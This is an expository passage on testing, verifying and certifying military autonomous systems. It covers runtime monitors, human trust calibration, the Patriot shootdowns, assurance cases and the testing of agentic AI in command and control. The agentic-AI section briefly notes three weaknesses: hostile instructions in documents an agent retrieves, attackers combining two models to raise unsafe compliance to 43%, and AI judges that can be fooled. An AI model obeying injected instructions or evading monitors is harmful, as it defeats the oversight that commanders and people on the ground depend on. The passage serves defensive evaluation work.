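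The proof also covers only one decision at a time. Sasaki et al. (2026) distinguish this open-loop verification from closed-loop verification, which covers how a network and the machine it controls affect each other over time. An open-loop proof might show that the network always commands a left turn when a hill is on the right. A closed-loop proof would have to show that the aircraft misses the hill, so it needs a model of the wind, the delays and the aircraft's handling.

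One group of problems in the 2026 competition comes close to this. Engineers who can't write a suitable barrier function by hand for a complicated machine can train a network to act as one. The verifier must then prove that a system which starts inside the safe region can't leave it. The problems cover whole ranges of states rather than just those near a single example, but they involve only two to six variables and networks of up to about 4,000 parameters.

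*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that gives probabilities instead of certainty. To apply it to the search aircraft, a team would first measure how often the vision software makes each kind of error in the desert and turn the results into ranges. A program would then calculate the highest accident rate that error rates within those ranges could produce. Before using the aircraft in a new valley, the team would collect data there and estimate the probability that the valley's error rates also fall within the ranges.

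The answer combines the probability that the assumed ranges hold with the probability that a flight is safe if they do. The team might be 80% sure that the desert ranges hold in the valley, and the calculation might show that if they do, at least 99% of flights are safe. If the team assumes nothing about the case in which the ranges don't hold, it can claim only about a 79% chance that a flight will be safe. Reporting that figure is more honest than carrying the 99% over to the valley. Peper and colleagues have tried the method on only two simple simulated tasks, following a route between waypoints and driving a car up a steep hill.

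### Noticing unfamiliar inputs

The team can check a new valley in advance only if they know the aircraft will fly there. In service, the aircraft has to detect when a picture is unlike its training data. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) argue in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* that such systems will probably face situations they have not encountered before and still have to act.

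A detector's predictions can be uncertain in two ways. The first is like the uncertainty about a coin toss, which more data does not reduce. If a tree hides half of a vehicle, the detector may be unable to tell a lorry from a trailer however many pictures it trains on. The second comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data can reduce it. A detector trained without any images of snow has this kind of uncertainty when it snows, and a monitor for unfamiliar inputs should then raise an alarm.

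The detector's own score is a poor way to spot unfamiliar pictures, because the detector is trained to distinguish "vehicle" from "no vehicle" and may give a high score to a picture that resembles neither. One alternative is to train several detectors on the same pictures from different starting points and treat disagreement as a warning, since they tend to agree on familiar scenes. Another is to compare the detector's internal response to a new picture with its responses to the training pictures, and raise an alarm if it is far from all of them.

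The measured accuracy of such a monitor depends on which unfamiliar pictures the testers choose, so no single figure describes how well it works. A monitor that catches 95% of snow scenes may catch few dust storms. Most alarms can also be false, because unfamiliar pictures are rare. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of unfamiliar pictures and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. At two pictures a second, the aircraft takes 21,600 pictures on a three-hour flight, of which perhaps one in 1,000 is unfamiliar. The monitor raises about 17 correct alarms and 1,080 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

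The engineers could require five alarms in a row. This would remove almost all the false alarms if the errors were independent. But pictures taken half a second apart look much the same, so a false alarm on one makes a false alarm on the next more likely, and so the engineers have to measure alarms per flight instead of calculating them from single pictures.

A detector can handle an unfamiliar picture correctly and still make mistakes on familiar ones. It may easily find a black lorry on snow, even though the picture is unfamiliar, but misjudge a familiar-looking picture of a hay trailer beside a barn. Testers therefore need to measure how many of the detector's mistakes the monitor catches, as well as how many unfamiliar pictures it flags.

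### Who checks the monitor

A monitor can make a very demanding safety claim testable. Suppose the learned controller heads for an obstacle on one flight in 1,000, and the monitor and backup fail in one such emergency out of 1,000. If the failures are independent, the aircraft hits an obstacle on one flight in a million. Testing that rate directly would take about three million flights without a collision. But about 3,000 flights in which the controller never heads for an obstacle, and 3,000 staged emergencies in which the monitor and backup work, would support the two one-in-1,000 rates.

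A monitor gives less protection if it can fail for the same reason as the controller. If 1% of the controller's failures have a cause that also disables the monitor, such as jammed satellite navigation, the collision rate rises to about one in 90,000. A monitor that uses the same camera as the detector may miss the same hill. The monitor should therefore have its own sensors and processor where possible, and testers should feed it false positions, late data and blank pictures.

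The backup also depends on the systems that carry out its commands. When a prototype YFQ-42 uncrewed fighter crashed in April 2026, the fault came from a newly designed autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. If a backup sends its commands through a faulty autopilot, the aircraft may crash even if the backup correctly decides to climb.

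Engineers can often verify the monitor's switching rule more thoroughly than the learned controller, because the rule is short and has few possible states. The Department of Defense lists model checking, in which a program examines every state of a simplified model, and theorem proving, in which engineers construct a mathematical proof with a computer's help. It warns that such methods may not suit complex interactions with the physical world. For example, engineers can use them to prove that the monitor orders a climb when the altimeter reads below 100 metres, but not that the reading is correct.

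Verifiers make mistakes too. Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect or unsupported answer from the winning program, 94 from another and 955 from one with a last-minute bug. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that rounding could make the same counterexample produce different outputs on different hardware, so a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not quite hold on the aircraft's computer. The competition's organisers include problems with known answers to catch faulty verifiers, and eventually hope to require proofs that another program can check.

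### Limits that nobody can write down

These methods work best when people can state the limit as a boundary. Distance from a hillside is a good barrier function because it is a number that everyone agrees must stay above zero. Fuel in the tank minus the fuel needed to get home is another. The decision to search the west first has no such number, and engineers could only calculate one by making the judgement they wanted to check.

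An aircraft can obey every constraint and still be useless. For example, it could circle one barn for three hours at a safe height, inside its area, with plenty of fuel. The cautious choice is not always safe either, because a backup that sends the aircraft home at the first doubt endangers soldiers who are relying on it to warn them of an ambush. Constraints can also conflict, as when the only climb that clears a ridge leads into another country's airspace. People have to decide beforehand which constraint the aircraft should break.

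Engineers can limit the damage from a system's poor judgement. For example, they might require two pictures from different angles before an aircraft reports a lorry, or allow no more than ten reports an hour. Even if a monitor enforces both rules perfectly, every report could still be wrong.

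## Measuring whether supervisors rely on the system when they should

When the search aircraft mistakes a hay trailer for a lorry, the supervisor can still look at the picture and reject the report. This helps only if the supervisor rejects wrong reports more often than right ones, which a tester can't learn by measuring the aircraft alone. ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, the report of a 2021 workshop at a University of Maryland laboratory, recommends that testers evaluate the human and the machine as one system, and check whether operators ignore useful help or rely on the machine when they shouldn't.

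### Too much trust and too little

The idea of calibrated trust owes much to *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people use automatic equipment. The review describes the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

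The ship's crew overtrusted their equipment, trusting it more than its abilities justified, while the mill operators undertrusted theirs. A campaign to raise trust might have helped the mills, but it would have made the crew even less likely to check their position. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, therefore advise against designing systems to maximise trust. They add that vendors usually have an interest in doing so, so testers need to measure both how much people trust a system and how much they should.

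A supervisor's trust can match a system's average reliability but be wrong for each setting in which the system works. Suppose half of the detector's reports come from desert, where 95% are right, and half come from towns, where 65% are right. A supervisor who believes 80% are right in both places has the correct average, but undertrusts the detector over desert and overtrusts it over towns. Lee and See call this poor resolution, because a large change in the system's ability produces little change in trust. They also want trust to be specific to functions and moments. For example, a supervisor might trust the aircraft's routes but not its labels, and trust the labels less in haze.

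Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time can all make a supervisor's reliance differ from their trust. A supervisor who doubts a report may accept it anyway because six more are waiting for review.

### One hundred recommendations

Good and bad reliance are easiest to tell apart when testers know which recommendations were right. Suppose the aircraft gives three supervisors the same 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong. The first supervisor accepts them all. The second looks at the pictures and rejects 12, of which 7 are wrong and 5 are right. The third also rejects 12, but picks them at random.

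| | Accepts everything | Checks the pictures | Rejects 12 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors passed | 10 | 3 | about 9 |
| Good calls lost | 0 | 5 | about 11 |
| Correct final decisions | 90% | 92% | about 80% |
| Recommendations accepted | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| Right ones accepted | 100% | 94% | 88% |
| Wrong ones accepted | 100% | 30% | 88% |

The first two supervisors have nearly the same accuracy, although one passed more than three times as many errors as the other. The most informative comparison is between the last two, who have the same overall acceptance rate. The supervisor who checks the pictures accepts right recommendations 64 percentage points more often than wrong ones. For each of the others, the gap is zero.

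The army should choose between the first two supervisors by comparing the harm each kind of mistake does. Checking stopped seven errors but rejected five correct calls, so it was worthwhile if accepting an error does more than five-sevenths as much harm as rejecting a correct call. If accepting a false report only sends soldiers to look at a trailer, while rejecting a correct one leads them into an ambush, accepting everything may be better.

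A supervisor's skill at rejecting errors is hard to measure because a good system makes few errors. The second supervisor rejected 7 of 10 wrong recommendations, and the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 40% to 89%. To estimate a rate near 70% to within 10 points, testers need about 81 wrong recommendations. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, the supervisor must review 810 of them, which takes about 40 hours at 20 an hour. If engineers improve the aircraft until it makes one error in a hundred, the same measurement takes about 400 hours.

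Testers can save time by planting errors. If half of the recommendations were wrong, the test would take only about eight hours, but the supervisor would soon notice and start checking everything. It is better to plant errors at a realistic rate and combine the results of many supervisors. The average will be fairly precise, though it may hide a supervisor who accepts everything.

### Questionnaires, behaviour and the body

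Testers often don't know which recommendations were right, or want to know why a supervisor accepted them, so they use other measures too.

| Measure | What it captures | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | What people think of the system | They may act differently |
| Acceptances and interventions | What people do | Boredom or overload can look like trust |
| Response time | Whether there was time for a check | A long pause may be care or distraction |
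| Eye movements | Whether the supervisor looked at the evidence | Looking is not the same as understanding |
| Heart rate and sweating | Stress and effort | Heat, danger or another task can cause the same change |

The 12-item Trust in Automation Scale, or Jian scale, is a widely used questionnaire published in 2000. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested it in two studies and found it a valid and reliable measure of trust in AI. The paper also tested a short form, which is more practical for supervisors who must answer repeatedly during a trial.

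The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), from the Institute for Defense Analyses, has nine statements. Four concern understanding, such as "I understand the system's limitations", and five concern performance, such as "The system performs consistently". Supervisors can strongly agree that they understand the system's limitations and still be wrong about them. Testers could check this understanding by showing a supervisor 20 pictures and asking which ones the detector will label correctly.

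Even a perfect questionnaire would measure only trust. Testers would still have to compare the score with the aircraft's performance to know whether supervisors trusted the aircraft too much or too little.

Response times are most useful when they are very short. If the picture takes five seconds to load and the supervisor accepts the report in two, the supervisor can't have checked the report against the picture. Physiological signals need more careful interpretation, because a supervisor's heart may race from distrust of the aircraft or because the control station is under attack.

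### How well answers predict behaviour

Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, tested whether TOAST scores predict what people do. They analysed the choices of 294 people, recruited online, who sorted pictures of bullets and empty casings with a program called Helper. Helper was right 90% of the time for half of them and 60% of the time for the rest. Participants first chose whether to use Helper for one picture at a time. They then chose for four pictures at once, with a penalty of 1 to 100 points for each mistake.

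The scores did change with performance. After the first stage, people with the poor Helper trusted it less than before, while trust in the good one stayed about the same. After the second stage, trust fell in both groups.

But the final scores had almost no relationship with reliance. The correlation was −0.032, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. With 294 people, the 95% interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.08, so the scores could explain at most about 2% of the variation in reliance.

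This result is weaker than it looks, because Porter and Fealing measured reliance by how sharply a person's choices changed as the penalty rose. Someone who always used Helper and someone who never did would both score zero, so the measure can't distinguish complete reliance from complete rejection. The stakes were also low, since the most anyone could win was an extra dollar.

*The relationship of trust and dependence*, a review of earlier research, found that people's trust in automation correlated weakly, on average, with their use of it. When experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use. Fink, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Does Trust Even Matter?*, studied people who said they distrusted driverless vehicles but then chose to use them. Testers can reasonably use questionnaires to learn what worries supervisors, but not to predict which supervisors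 will catch a wrong report.

Personality questionnaires may be even less help in choosing supervisors. Lee and See cite an experiment in which, under one condition, people who scored high for complacency about automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while the others detected 18.7%.

### Trials with soldiers

In 2023 the Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to find better ways to measure trust. As part of this work, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a table-top war game to live firing with armed drones and four-legged robots. They thought general questionnaires missed what matters in battle, so they wrote one that asked soldiers to compare the machine with a human "battle buddy".

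Mezzacappa and colleagues checked the questionnaire with factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer in similar ways. Data from 67 soldiers at three of the events produced four groups. One concerned whether the machine worked and followed the plan, one concerned its dangers, and one compared it with a soldier. The fourth made little sense because its questions expressed trust but counted against trust in the model. They concluded that this version might not measure trust clearly, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

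In the live-fire trial, eighteen soldiers in three groups used drones that performed at different levels. This design could have shown whether the soldiers' trust varied with the drones' performance, but the trial ended when all three drones broke. Only four of the six soldiers who tried the armed robot managed to aim its weapon accurately and complete a practice round.

The most useful contribution so far from Mezzacappa and colleagues is their method. They questioned soldiers before training, after training and after missions, and filmed them at work. In a virtual exercise with 26 soldiers, they recorded both trust and reliance, so they can compare the two in people who know the job. They were still analysing their data when they published, and did not report how closely the soldiers' trust matched the machines' performance.

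### Whether explanations help

Supervisors might rely on a system more sensibly if they understood it. Porter and Fealing gave half of their participants a description of how Helper worked and the rest an irrelevant text of similar length. They concluded that understanding a good system is the key to maintaining trust in it, but the tests behind their main results compare the good Helper with the poor one, not people who read the description with people who didn't. Another 120 people quit early, and 63% of them were in the group that got the description, so those who stayed may have been unusually patient.

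*Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) reports two experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, in which people decided whether to close a school because of expected snow. A program gave them a forecast that was 70% or 90% reliable, with or without the raw data they could use to check it. The program's errors came from the difficulty of predicting noisy weather in one experiment and from miscalculation in the other. As the title states, error type, reliability, and transparency all affected use.

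A change in how supervisors use the system may not be an improvement, though. For example, the search aircraft might add an explanation to each recommendation, after which the supervisor who checks the pictures accepts 89 of the 90 right recommendations and 8 of the 10 wrong ones. The acceptance rate rises from 88% to 97%, and the supervisor would probably report more trust. But the share of correct decisions falls slightly, from 92% to 91%, and the supervisor now accepts eight wrong recommendations instead of three.

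Razin and Alexander cite research suggesting that people often decide whether to trust a system from a general impression of it, without examining each explanation, so even a false explanation can reassure them. Explanations can also add to supervisors' workload and make them distrust a good system. Testers should therefore give explanations to a randomly chosen half of the supervisors and compare how many right and wrong recommendations each group accepts.

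### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three people. Patriot's autonomous mode had known problems against aircraft, but the Army had judged it suitable for missile defence under human supervision.

According to Razin and Alexander, the operators in both cases had enough time to examine the tracks and see that these were not missiles. They could have stopped the launch or destroyed the interceptors in flight, but did neither because the Army had trained them to trust the system instead of questioning unusual information.

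Patriot's successes contributed to this confidence. The Army had praised its performance in the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2003 it intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. But that record does not measure how often the system mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile. In Lee and See's terms, the operators' trust was not specific enough to the function.

The tests before the war could easily have missed the problem. They included a few live interceptions of aircraft, tens of passes by real aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. Friendly aircraft made tens of thousands of flights during the war, many with features the tests had not included. If 20,000 of those flights were at risk, two shootdowns would be a rate of one in 10,000. Even 500 perfectly realistic test flights would have had only a 5% chance of producing a shootdown.

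Overtrust was only one cause of the accidents. Razin and Alexander write that many factors contributed to each accident, and that removing any one of them would have prevented it. We also can't judge from the accidents how good Patriot operators were at rejecting false alarms overall, because that depends on how many others they caught. An exercise with planted false tracks could have measured this before the war.

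### Whether there is time to intervene

A supervisor can have perfectly calibrated trust and still be unable to help. To stop the search aircraft from leaving its area, the supervisor has to notice the problem, decide what to do and send an order. If this takes 20 seconds, the aircraft flies 1,000 metres, then needs about 465 more to respond and turn. The first warning therefore has to appear when the aircraft is still almost 1.5 kilometres from the boundary. If it appears at 800 metres, the supervisor can't prevent the crossing, and testers should treat the aircraft as unsupervised in that emergency.

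Supervising several aircraft leaves less time for each. Let each aircraft send 20 reports an hour, at random times, and let a check take 45 seconds on average. If the length of a check varies randomly around that average in the way that simple queueing models assume, then

average wait = 45 seconds × ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of the supervisor's time that checking takes up.

| Aircraft | Time spent checking | Average wait before a check |
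|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 15 seconds |
| 2 | 50% | 45 seconds |
| 3 | 75% | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 4 | 100% | Keeps growing |

With three aircraft, a lorry moving at 10 metres a second would travel an average of 1.8 kilometres between the report and the end of the check. With four, the supervisor has to accept some reports unchecked to keep up, however little they trust the detector. The table's figures are also optimistic, because they leave out any time the supervisor spends resting, answering the radio or flying an aircraft by hand.

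Testers can measure the real limit by planting faults while varying the number of aircraft and the length of the warning, then counting how often supervisors intervene in time. The tests should include long, quiet stretches as well as busy ones, since a supervisor who has seen no fault for three hours may be slow to notice the next.

AI that speeds up decisions can leave people less time to check them. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) describes a two-week US Air Force experiment in May 2026 with AI tools for managing battles. Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the team responsible, said early results showed much faster decisions and the potential to give commanders many more options. If commanders received twice as many options and decided in half the time, they would have a quarter as long to consider each one. Testers would need to report how many bad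 options commanders rejected, along with the results on speed.

### The Air Force debate of 2026

The Air Force's plans for uncrewed fighters have made this a public argument. Former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall told a meeting in July 2026 that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, the service should "let the AI do it" (Stassis, 2026, *‘Let the AI do it’*). Kendall also considered simulations and exercises key to increasing operators' trust in the new drones (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). Such exercises will help operators calibrate their trust only if they also see the drones fail and learn when to expect failure.

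At the Air Force's main annual conference in September, Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone weapons company Epirus, said that trust is crucial when a crew has only seconds to respond to a swarm. Barrett (2026), in *‘It’s not science fiction’*, reports that Hiatt expects humans to begin in the loop and eventually move outside it. Hiatt called building trust in his company's kind of weapon a matter of "physics fact".

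Hiatt is right that a crew with seconds to act can't check every target. But physics can show only what a beam does to a drone, not whether the software has correctly told an enemy drone from a friendly one. Patriot shot down friendly aircraft because it misidentified them. If the crew won't have time to check during an attack, testers have to measure the software's mistakes beforehand, without counting on the crew to catch them.

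According to the headline of Defense One's *Will airmen trust AI?* (2026), the Air Force's future plans depend on the answer. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's earlier *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the service's command and control programmes, favours starting with narrow uses in which operators have a good idea of what the result should look like and can second-guess the system. This makes errors easier to catch, but it offers little help with tasks that people hand to AI because they can't do them quickly enough themselves.

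Kendall's condition also leaves out the comparison between the AI alone and the AI with a supervisor. If the search aircraft makes 90 correct decisions out of 100 and a person working alone makes 85, the AI is better than the person. But the supervisor who checked the aircraft's pictures raised the total to 92, while the one who rejected reports at random lowered it to about 80. Before removing the supervisor, the army would need to test the aircraft alone, the person alone and the two together, at the speed and workload they would face in war.

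## From test results to a decision to delegate

Suppose the army has run those tests and now wants the search aircraft to send its reports straight to the unit's map, without a supervisor approving each one. Besides the test results, the army needs someone to explain why the aircraft's behaviour on a test range is a good guide to its behaviour in use, and someone to accept the risk that the explanation is wrong.

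### Claims, evidence and the argument between them

*What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (Tate, 2019), a briefing from the Institute for Defense Analyses, defines an assurance case as a structured argument that a system is dependable enough to field in a specific setting. An assurance case consists of claims about the system, evidence from tests and analysis, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims.

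The argument connecting the evidence to the claim is the easiest part to neglect. For example, the claim might be that 95% of the aircraft's reports are right over open desert, by day and in clear air. In 300 hours of test flights it sent 300 reports, and soldiers who checked them found a lorry in 285 cases. The evidence is good, with a 95% interval from about 92% to 97%. But the testers had hidden so many lorries that the aircraft found nearly one an hour. In a real area with a tenth as many, it would send about 28 correct reports in 300 hours and still about 15 false ones, because the boulders and abandoned trailers it mistakes for lorries would be just as common. Only about two thirds of its reports would be right, even though the detector was the same and the test results were counted correctly.

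A better claim is that the system makes at most one false report every ten hours on average. It made 15 in 300 hours of testing, or one every 20 hours, with a 95% interval from one every 36 hours to one every 12. These results support the claim however few lorries there are, provided that the real desert has no more lorry lookalikes than the test range.

An assurance case for letting the aircraft report without approval might contain five narrow claims, all for one version of the software.

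| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over open desert, by day and in clear air, the aircraft sends at most one false report in ten hours | 15 false reports in 300 hours, with drivers free to hide where they liked | The enemy may add decoys | Commander of the unit that uses the reports |
| Outside those conditions, it goes back to asking for approval | It did so on 97 of 100 flights into haze or over a town | Nobody tested it in a dust storm | Official who approves the aircraft for service |
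| It sends at most ten unapproved reports an hour | A proof of the rule that limits reports, and 1,000 simulated attempts to break it | The proof assumes that the aircraft's clock works | The army's software safety authority |
| Gunners look at the picture before they fire on an unapproved report | They did so for all 50 false reports that testers planted in an exercise | The result rules out only failure rates above about 6%, and gunners under attack may behave differently | Commander of the artillery |
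| The supervisor can restore approval within a minute | 60 successes in 60 attempts | Jamming may block the order but let reports through | Commander of the unit that uses the reports |

The fourth claim matters most. If gunners always look, a false report usually wastes only a few minutes. If they don't, the aircraft could direct fire at somebody's trailer every ten hours and still satisfy the first claim. The army should therefore use its next test days to test the gunners instead of flying another 300 hours over the desert.

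The Department of Defense advises programmes to look for "defeaters", which are reasons an argument might fail. One defeater for the first claim is that the detector might rely on fresh tyre tracks. The case should therefore also include evidence about how the detector works.

Tate argues for a single case covering safety, security and reliability, which different authorities usually judge separately. A painted decoy, for example, is a security problem that makes an aircraft less reliable. He admits he offers no proof that a single case would be easier to make.

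Assurance cases take a lot of work, and the Department of Defense warns that overall confidence in one is hard to assess. If the army is 95% sure of each of the five claims, it may be only 75% sure that all five are true. A 2004 industry standard that Tate quotes requires developers to build the case as they make design decisions, instead of writing it afterwards to justify the result. A team that starts after the tests will be tempted to claim whatever the tests happened to show.

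### Why the argument is weaker for AI agents

The search aircraft is a fairly stable system to test because its engineers have frozen the detector, it starts each flight with an empty map, and its camera is its only source of information about the area. An AI agent that gathers reports for a headquarters and proposes where to send units has none of these advantages. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a capability of this kind, and promised rigorous testing and oversight.

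Ulysse Richard, Heather Frase and colleagues asked how much confidence current tests can justify in such agents. For *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, published in August 2026, they screened 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, extracted 240 test practices, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They then identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie these practices, and sorted them into four groups.

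| Group | What testers assume | How an AI agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each one | Two orders to move a unit look alike, but one leaves the main attack unprotected |
| | They know the inputs in advance | The agent chooses its own sources, and a document it retrieves may contain hostile instructions |
| | The system's connections are fixed | It can gain new tools, databases and other agents after approval |
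| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of one stable process | Each step depends on the last, so small differences grow |
| | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | The agent's memory changes its behaviour while the version number stays the same |
| | The objective is fixed | The agent reorders its priorities, and an outsider can't easily tell good judgement from a misunderstanding |
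| Composability | Parts that work alone are a guide to how the whole will work | Separate agents produce sound plans for supply and attack that assume different timetables |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the authority and time to intervene | The agent changes, delegates and acts faster than the operator can follow |

Accurate test results for such an agent can still fail to support the claims made about it, even when those claims are well chosen. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment on composability in which attackers tried to get unsafe outputs from two AI models. Each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone, but attackers who combined the two succeeded 43% of the time.

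Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence doesn't support broad claims about how these systems will behave. They propose ten narrower claims that developers might be able to support as test methods mature.

| Narrower claim | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is trusted only in a limited role and setting | Scenarios sampled from a declared range of conditions | War is harder to describe in advance than road traffic |
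| Evaluators can recognise a bad plan even when the final answer looks fine | Checks on every step of a recorded run | AI models used as judges can be fooled |
| Rules check high-consequence actions before the agent takes them | Software that blocks forbidden actions | Many mission goals are too vague to turn into rules |
| Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from random variation | Many runs of one task from the same starting memory | A good average can hide local instability |
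| They can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Logs, replays, and runs with one memory altered | Few systems record where each memory came from |
| Corrections reach everything that depends on the wrong information in time | Tracing and repairing every copy | Harm can build up before the last copy is corrected |
| Confidence in the parts is established again for the assembled system | Tests of the whole team of agents, organised in different ways | In seven of ten recent designs, the reported effect was smaller than the variation between runs |
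| Testers can observe and test the messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages | The methods are new |
| They can trace a failure to its origin and describe how errors spread | Planted faults, and independent checks at each handover | A check may pass a message that is well formed but wrong |
| They can detect new abilities or goals that emerge from the group | Monitoring for gradual changes in behaviour | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

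The ten claims cover the first three groups of assumptions. Richard and colleagues did not assess human supervision, partly because doing so requires experiments with people, and partly because nobody can judge whether operators rely on an agent appropriately without a stable measure of its performance. Human oversight, one of the two usual promises alongside testing, therefore rests for now on an operator being present, with no evidence that the operator can do the job.

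The review by Richard and colleagues is a good checklist for anyone judging an assurance case, but it doesn't measure how often the assumptions fail in practice. They inferred most of the problems from descriptions of agents and tests, and ran no tests themselves. They used only public documents, so classified programmes may have solved some of these problems. They chose the specialists they interviewed from their own contacts.

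The same table also helps when the search aircraft's engineers propose a change. If they let the aircraft keep its map from one flight to the next, its behaviour will depend on where it has been, and the 300 hours of flights that began with an empty map will be weaker evidence.

### Handing over one task at a time

An army can delegate tasks gradually. In task-based certification, which the Department of Defense recommends, officials approve a system for particular tasks and add more as evidence accumulates. The search aircraft might first get permission to choose its own route, then to report without approval over desert by day. Permission for towns and for night flights would come later, and each would need its own scenarios and measures of success.

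Under this approach, testers judge whether the aircraft can do a useful job instead of whether it meets each requirement separately. Officials can also withhold approval for the tasks where the evidence is poor. The Department of Defense acknowledges that realistic scenarios are expensive and that grading a complex decision is somewhat subjective. When each task is certified separately, testers can also miss how the tasks interfere with each other, as route planning and detection did in the steep turns, so they need to examine permitted tasks together.

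Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses have proposed licensing adaptive systems much as officials license people. They argue that the normal sequence of tests can't cover every decision an autonomous system might face, especially if it keeps learning after release. A licence would suit such a system because it permits the holder to act in situations the examiner never tested, and officials can restrict or withdraw it.

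The comparison with people has weaknesses. A short test reveals much less about a vehicle detector than about a person. One examination could cover a thousand identical aircraft, but if each then learned from its own flights, they would soon differ, and the army would have to re-examine each one. And since a machine has no career to lose, any penalty would have to fall on the company or the unit responsible for it.

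Whitney and Melville (2025), in *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, set out a more detailed sequence for satellites. They trained an agent to choose between drifting, pointing the solar panels at the Sun, and slowing the spinning wheels that turn the satellite. Their scheme has six phases:

1. Train and test the agent on a digital copy of the satellite.
2. Examine its choices until operators understand them.
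3. Test its connections and functions on a ground model.
4. Test them on the satellite in orbit.
5. Let it recommend actions, with a person approving each one.
6. Let it act alone, within types of action that people have approved beforehand.

The last two phases can overlap, because operators might let the agent charge the battery by itself while they still approve everything else.

Whitney and Melville completed work on the first four phases, but the agent wasn't ready for the fifth. In the second phase, they gave it cases where the right choice was obvious, such as a nearly empty battery. Its first answers looked random. After they made the training harder, it chose to drift almost regardless of its situation. When the software ran in orbit, it recorded the agent's choices without carrying them out, and Whitney and Melville discovered that some measurements were reaching the agent in the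 wrong columns.

The fourth phase worked, since it exposed a data fault that could have been dangerous if the agent had been in control. But the agent reached orbit after failing the checks in the second phase. This was harmless because it had no authority there, but it shows that phased testing is a safeguard only if someone enforces a pass mark for each phase. Whitney and Melville plan to repeat the earlier phases until the agent passes.

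The search aircraft could go through a similar silent trial. For a month, its software would mark the reports it would have sent without approval. The supervisor, who couldn't see the marks, would approve and reject reports as usual. Soldiers would then check a random sample of the marked reports on the ground, including some that the supervisor had rejected.

### What standard to require

Every stage needs a pass mark. With a fixed threshold, such as one false report in ten hours, everyone knows beforehand what counts as a pass, and a developer can't argue for a lower standard after a bad result. But someone has to choose the number. If it is too strict, the army keeps using a worse system, and if it is too lenient, the aircraft can pass and still be a nuisance.

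Human performance provides a basis for the number. The Department of Defense suggests using the proficiency standards that human operators already must meet. Suppose trained observers in a crewed aircraft send one false report every eight hours over the same desert. The search aircraft does better if it sends one every 20 hours. Comparison with people can also help where there is no answer key, since experienced pilots could grade search routes without knowing whether a person or a machine chose them. Whitney and Melville describe a proposed mission, DORRE, that would give the same events to teams of students and to software on eight small satellites, then compare their cost, speed, quality and risk.

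Human standards don't exist for every task, and a system can match the human average yet carry different risks. If fifty search aircraft use the same detector, a decoy that fools one of them will probably fool the rest on the same day, whereas fifty human observers would make different mistakes.

The army can also compare the risk of delegating with the risk of not delegating. Suppose the aircraft flies 240 hours a month and sends about 12 false reports, eight of which a supervisor would have stopped. Suppose also that waiting for approval makes the unit lose track of 15 lorries a month. Delegating would then cause eight more wasted patrols a month but prevent the unit from losing track of 15 lorries, so it would be worthwhile unless a wasted patrol did nearly twice as much harm as losing track of a lorry.

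Comparing a system's expected harm with that of the alternative is the most relevant test, but also the easiest to manipulate, because both the harm and the alternative are partly guesses. An advocate can make any system look good by comparing it with having nothing, when the real alternative is often the same aircraft with a supervisor. Averages also work badly for rare disasters, such as an attack on a school. A sensible approach is to set fixed limits on harms that no benefit can justify, and compare expected results for everything else.

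### What the Pentagon requires of autonomous weapons

The United States has a formal procedure for weapons. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is meant to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

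Senior officials generally have to approve such a weapon twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need.

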